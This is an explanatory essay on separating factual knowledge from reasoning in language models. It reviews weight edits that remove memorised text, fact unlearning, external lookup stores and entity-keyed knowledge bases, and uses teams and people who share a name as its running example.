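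Yang, Gao and Wu also found that a model's vectors were similar across the two conditions in the lower layers but diverged in the higher ones. They conclude that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. This evidence is correlational. The divergence could also arise because the higher layers prepare the next word, which is a bare letter in one condition and the start of an explanation in the other.

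### Cutting memorised text out of the weights

If knowledge and reasoning use different weights, we should be able to remove one and keep the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. They used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

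Some directions matter for many texts, so their curvature is high when averaged over a large sample. A direction that helps the model recite one passage matters a lot for that passage but hardly at all for others, so its average curvature is low. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove recitation first.

For each feed-forward matrix W, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded the vectors a that entered the matrix and the gradients g, which measure how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's output. From these they computed two averages:

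A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are the main directions of the inputs, and the eigenvalues μⱼ measure their strength. The eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, are the output directions to which the loss is most sensitive. The matrix can then be written as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature of each component is approximately λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together make up 60% of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the values of λ are 3 and 1, and those of μ are 4 and 1. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The largest is 60% of that total, so the edit would keep it and set the other three components to zero.

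The main test edited two matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo 2 7B. The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model could continue word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from examples of memorised text reduced the share to 6.0% for the training passages, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations.

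The edit had a cost. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text, equivalent to an increase of about 0.18 in the loss. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
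| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

This is good causal evidence for a partial separation, since the same edit damaged recall from memory and hardly affected reading. But arithmetic suffered even more than recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation depends on narrowly used directions. The edit separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, and this groups arithmetic with facts.

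Scores above 100% don't necessarily mean better reasoning. In the paper's example of an improvement, the edited model gets the right answer to "False or not (True) and False" only because two wrong steps happen to lead to it.

The edit also left most factual recall in place, and the losses were uneven. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. Accuracy generally fell more for rarer kinds of fact, although the ranking by frequency was approximate and came from a different model. The researchers did not test shared names, but this kind of removal could erase facts about a name's rarer bearer and leave those about the dominant one, which would make overshadowing worse.

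### Forgetting fifteen facts

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) propose in *Digital Metabolism* that forgetting facts can improve reasoning. They worked with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, and 15 facts about which country a city is in.

The training used a probe to identify each fact from the model's vectors at layer 20, and adjusted the model to make the probe fail. It also penalised the model for giving the right country from memory and rewarded it for giving the right country when a document stated the answer. A further penalty kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

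The model's recall without a document fell from 100% to 0%, while its answers from a document were all correct. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 15 facts. For these facts, the model now answered only from the text it was given.

The claim about reasoning has much less support. It rests on two worked problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Unlike the original model, the retrained model began its solutions with headings such as "Step 1". But the original had solved both problems correctly, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on the full set. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the new format could be a side effect of the training.

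They also offer a theoretical argument. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on factual recall, g_r the gradient of the loss on reasoning, and η the size of a training step. To a first approximation, a step along g_f changes the reasoning loss by at most

η × δ × ‖g_f‖ × ‖g_r‖

where δ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradients. If they are at right angles, δ is zero and the step does no immediate harm to reasoning. The researchers measured a cosine of 0.11, but between recalling a fact and answering from a document. They did not measure it for mathematics, where the results from Goodfire suggest that the overlap with recall could be larger.

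A failed probe doesn't prove that the facts are gone either. This probe could detect only simple linear patterns in one layer, and Peng and colleagues note that the information may persist elsewhere. Facts often survive an edit that appears to have worked, as Harry Potter's old school did with AlphaEdit. Similarly, after older methods have removed a memorised passage, starting the prompt at a different point can bring it back. Merullo and colleagues found that their edit was far less sensitive to this.

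A stricter test would reteach the model the facts about 10 of the 15 countries and then ask about the other five. If the model could answer those questions again too, the earlier training had blocked access to the facts without removing them.

### Stores that use words as keys

Another approach is to build the model with a separate store for facts from the start. Whether this helps with shared names depends on how the model looks up entries. If it uses the name alone, everything with that name shares one entry.

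Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a lookup table developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each position, the software takes the last two tokens and the last three, converts them to a standard lower-case form, and uses a fixed formula to turn them into row numbers. The rows it finds are combined into one vector, from which the model computes a key k and a value v. A gate then decides how much of the value to use:

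α = σ(h·k / √d)

added vector = αv

Here h is the token's current vector, d is the length of the vectors, and σ is the logistic function. The model scales h and k to a standard size first.

Engram looks up rows by string, so "the Cardinals" retrieves the same rows whichever team it refers to, though "Arizona Cardinals" has rows of its own. Engram also converts text to lower case, which discards the capital letter that can help distinguish the team from the birds.

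Cheng and colleagues designed the gate partly to deal with words that have several meanings. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, the gate can shrink it, but only as a whole. Suppose the value for "the Cardinals" supports "St. Louis" with a strength of 0.9 and "Glendale" with 0.1. A gate of 0.2 reduces these to 0.18 and 0.02, so the ratio is still nine to one in favour of St. Louis. The rest of the network has to pick the right team. The gate at the name also can't use a clue that comes later, because the model processes text from left to right.

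Engram moves facts out of the main network fairly well. When the researchers switched off its table in a model with 27 billion weights, scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original values, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. Some of the loss may come from disruption rather than missing facts, because the model had never learned to work without the table.

Engram also improved reasoning. It scored 55.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9% for a model of the same size without a table. On the factual questions in PopQA, the score rose only from 19.2% to 19.4%. Cheng and colleagues think the table leaves more layers available for reasoning because the early layers no longer have to assemble names. In an ordinary model, the vector for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" may represent a country at first and Diana only at the sixth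 layer. This suggests that knowledge and reasoning share a limited number of layers in an ordinary model, even if they can be partly separated.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, use a database that people can read. A language model went through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and extracted 54.6 million facts in the form

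(entity, relation) → value

A stored entry might pair (Napoleon, birth date) with the value 15 August 1769. The training text has a lookup before each such fact, and the training loss excludes the fact's value, so training does not reward the model for memorising it. When the finished model writes a lookup, the software finds the entry whose wording is most similar to the lookup and inserts its value into the text.

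A model with 382 million weights, trained with lookups, wrote biographies in which reliable sources supported 31.9% of the statements, compared with 14.0% for the same model trained without lookups. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0%. Lookups did not affect general language ability. Deleting entries also made a model forget a group of invented authors without harming its other answers, whereas the best competing unlearning method reduced its general performance.

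Some facts still stayed in the weights. On a test of completing statements with a missing fact, the 382-million-weight model scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it. Lucky or educated guesses may explain part of the second score. Deleting an entry from the database removes a fact completely only if training had kept that fact out of the weights.

This database also uses strings as keys, because a lookup contains only a name and a relation. If both teams are stored as "Cardinals", a lookup for (Cardinals, home city) matches both St. Louis and Glendale, because it includes none of the surrounding text that could show which team is meant. Writing "Arizona Cardinals" in the lookup would solve the problem, but the model would have to identify the team first. Deleting facts by name would affect everyone who shares that name, as ChatGPT's name filter did. A successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026),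 uses continuous queries, which could in principle carry some of the context that a written name lacks.

*KARLA* (2026) describes a system that uses entities as keys. A separate component decides which entry in a knowledge base a name refers to, and the system then looks up the fact. Replacing that component with a simple nearest match changed accuracy on PopQA by only about one point. But the test used a version of PopQA in which ambiguous names had already been replaced with the titles of Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't show that the component is unnecessary. According to the paper, the choice of entity will probably matter much more in real use.

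*Intern-S2-Mobius* is a 35-billion-weight model that SGLang's *Intern S2 Mobius* describes as a continuation of Qwen3.5. The whole network shares one large feed-forward memory, which attention modules called reasoners query repeatedly using the model's current vectors. The key is therefore a vector rather than a string or an entity. A vector can reflect a clue that came before the name, so the two teams need not share a slot. But separate slots are not guaranteed, and if the clue comes after the name, the teams' vectors at the name are still identical. The model's developers report that it performs comparably to other models with less training data and runs faster. These results are evidence of efficiency more than of clean separation.

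### An entry for each bearer

A store keyed by entity needs a way to create the entities. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski showed in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (August 2026) that language models can do most of this work. They asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the things named in the answers, and so on. Each entry in the resulting knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, has an identifier, a name and a short description.

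For example, the model lists "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The software finds the five existing entries with the most similar names and gives their descriptions to GPT-5-mini, along with the new fact. One of these entries is the capital of Bavaria, which can't be an actor's notable work. GPT-5-mini can reply that none of the entries match, and GPT-5.1 then writes a description for a new entry, the 2005 film. A second check compares this description with those of other entries called "Munich". Later requests for facts include the description, so that the model answers about the film.

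The result has about 1.6 million entries, including 131,990 that share a name with at least one other. For example, 309 are called "Faculty of Law". The researchers checked 100 cases in which the software had matched a new mention to an existing entry with the same name, and 98 were right. They also checked 100 pairs of entries that share a name and found that every pair was two different things, though with a sample that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The software was less accurate at matching different names for the same thing, with 91 out of 100 correct.

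A version that used names as keys did much worse, listing 365 members of the eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 listed 30. The eurozone has 21 members, so descriptions did not prevent every error.

These figures show that current models can very reliably distinguish people or things that share a name when software gives each one its own entry. Building the knowledge base doesn't change GPT-5.1's weights, which still contain all the same facts. A related demonstration, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), links names in a user's text to these entries, which a system that answered questions from the knowledge base would also have to do.

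### Whether choosing a bearer takes knowledge

The main argument against complete separation is that a model needs knowledge to choose an entry from the store, just as it does to recognise whether a document is about the right Cardinals. A model that has never encountered the football team has no basis for treating it as a possible meaning of "the Cardinals" in a question.

One reply is that the store can supply this knowledge too. The software looks up "Cardinals" and puts every candidate in the prompt with a description, such as "American football team in Arizona" or "baseball team in St. Louis". The model then only has to compare the descriptions with the question. *Select, Don't Train* (2026) argues for this kind of modular design, in which a language model makes the final selection.

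The evidence supports part of this reply. Models tested in the invented world of *SynthWorlds* could read and combine pages about people they had never encountered. Goodfire's edited model kept nearly all its ability to answer from a supplied text after losing some of its recall. GPTKB 2.0 shows that short descriptions are usually enough to tell namesakes apart. So a model can probably choose between namesakes without having memorised them.

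But it does need general knowledge, such as which sport has quarterbacks. GPT-5-mini, which made the choices for GPTKB 2.0, had all of its ordinary knowledge, so its success doesn't show that a model without such knowledge could do the same. The descriptions could mention quarterbacks, but then they would also need to mention touchdowns, field goals and every other word that might be a clue, and the model would have to understand those words too.

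One name in a question can help identify another. In a question about Larry Fitzgerald's years with the Cardinals, "the Cardinals" means the football team, because he was a receiver for it. A model that had lost this fact could look him up, but his father, a sportswriter, has the same name, so the software would also have to work out which Larry Fitzgerald is meant. The rest of the question would usually settle this, since only the son played for the Cardinals. But the software would have to compare combinations of entries for the two names, which is harder than matching one description.

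The list of candidates may also be incomplete. In a sample of 1,000 entries from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, and most private people are in neither. If the only David Mayer in the store is a historian, a model asked about a schoolchild of that name has to detect that the entry is about someone else. Even good descriptions don't help with a question such as "Where do the Cardinals play?", which doesn't indicate which team is meant.

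Researchers could test how much knowledge the choice requires by inventing two teams with the same name, one described as a baseball team and the other as an American football team. Half the questions would use an ordinary word such as "quarterback" as the clue, and half would use the name of an invented player whose team appears only in the store. A model would answer the questions before and after an edit like Goodfire's. If the edited model could still use the ordinary clues and look up the invented players, facts about particular people and teams could safely be moved outside the model. If it failed on "quarterback", the edit would have removed knowledge the model needs to use the store.
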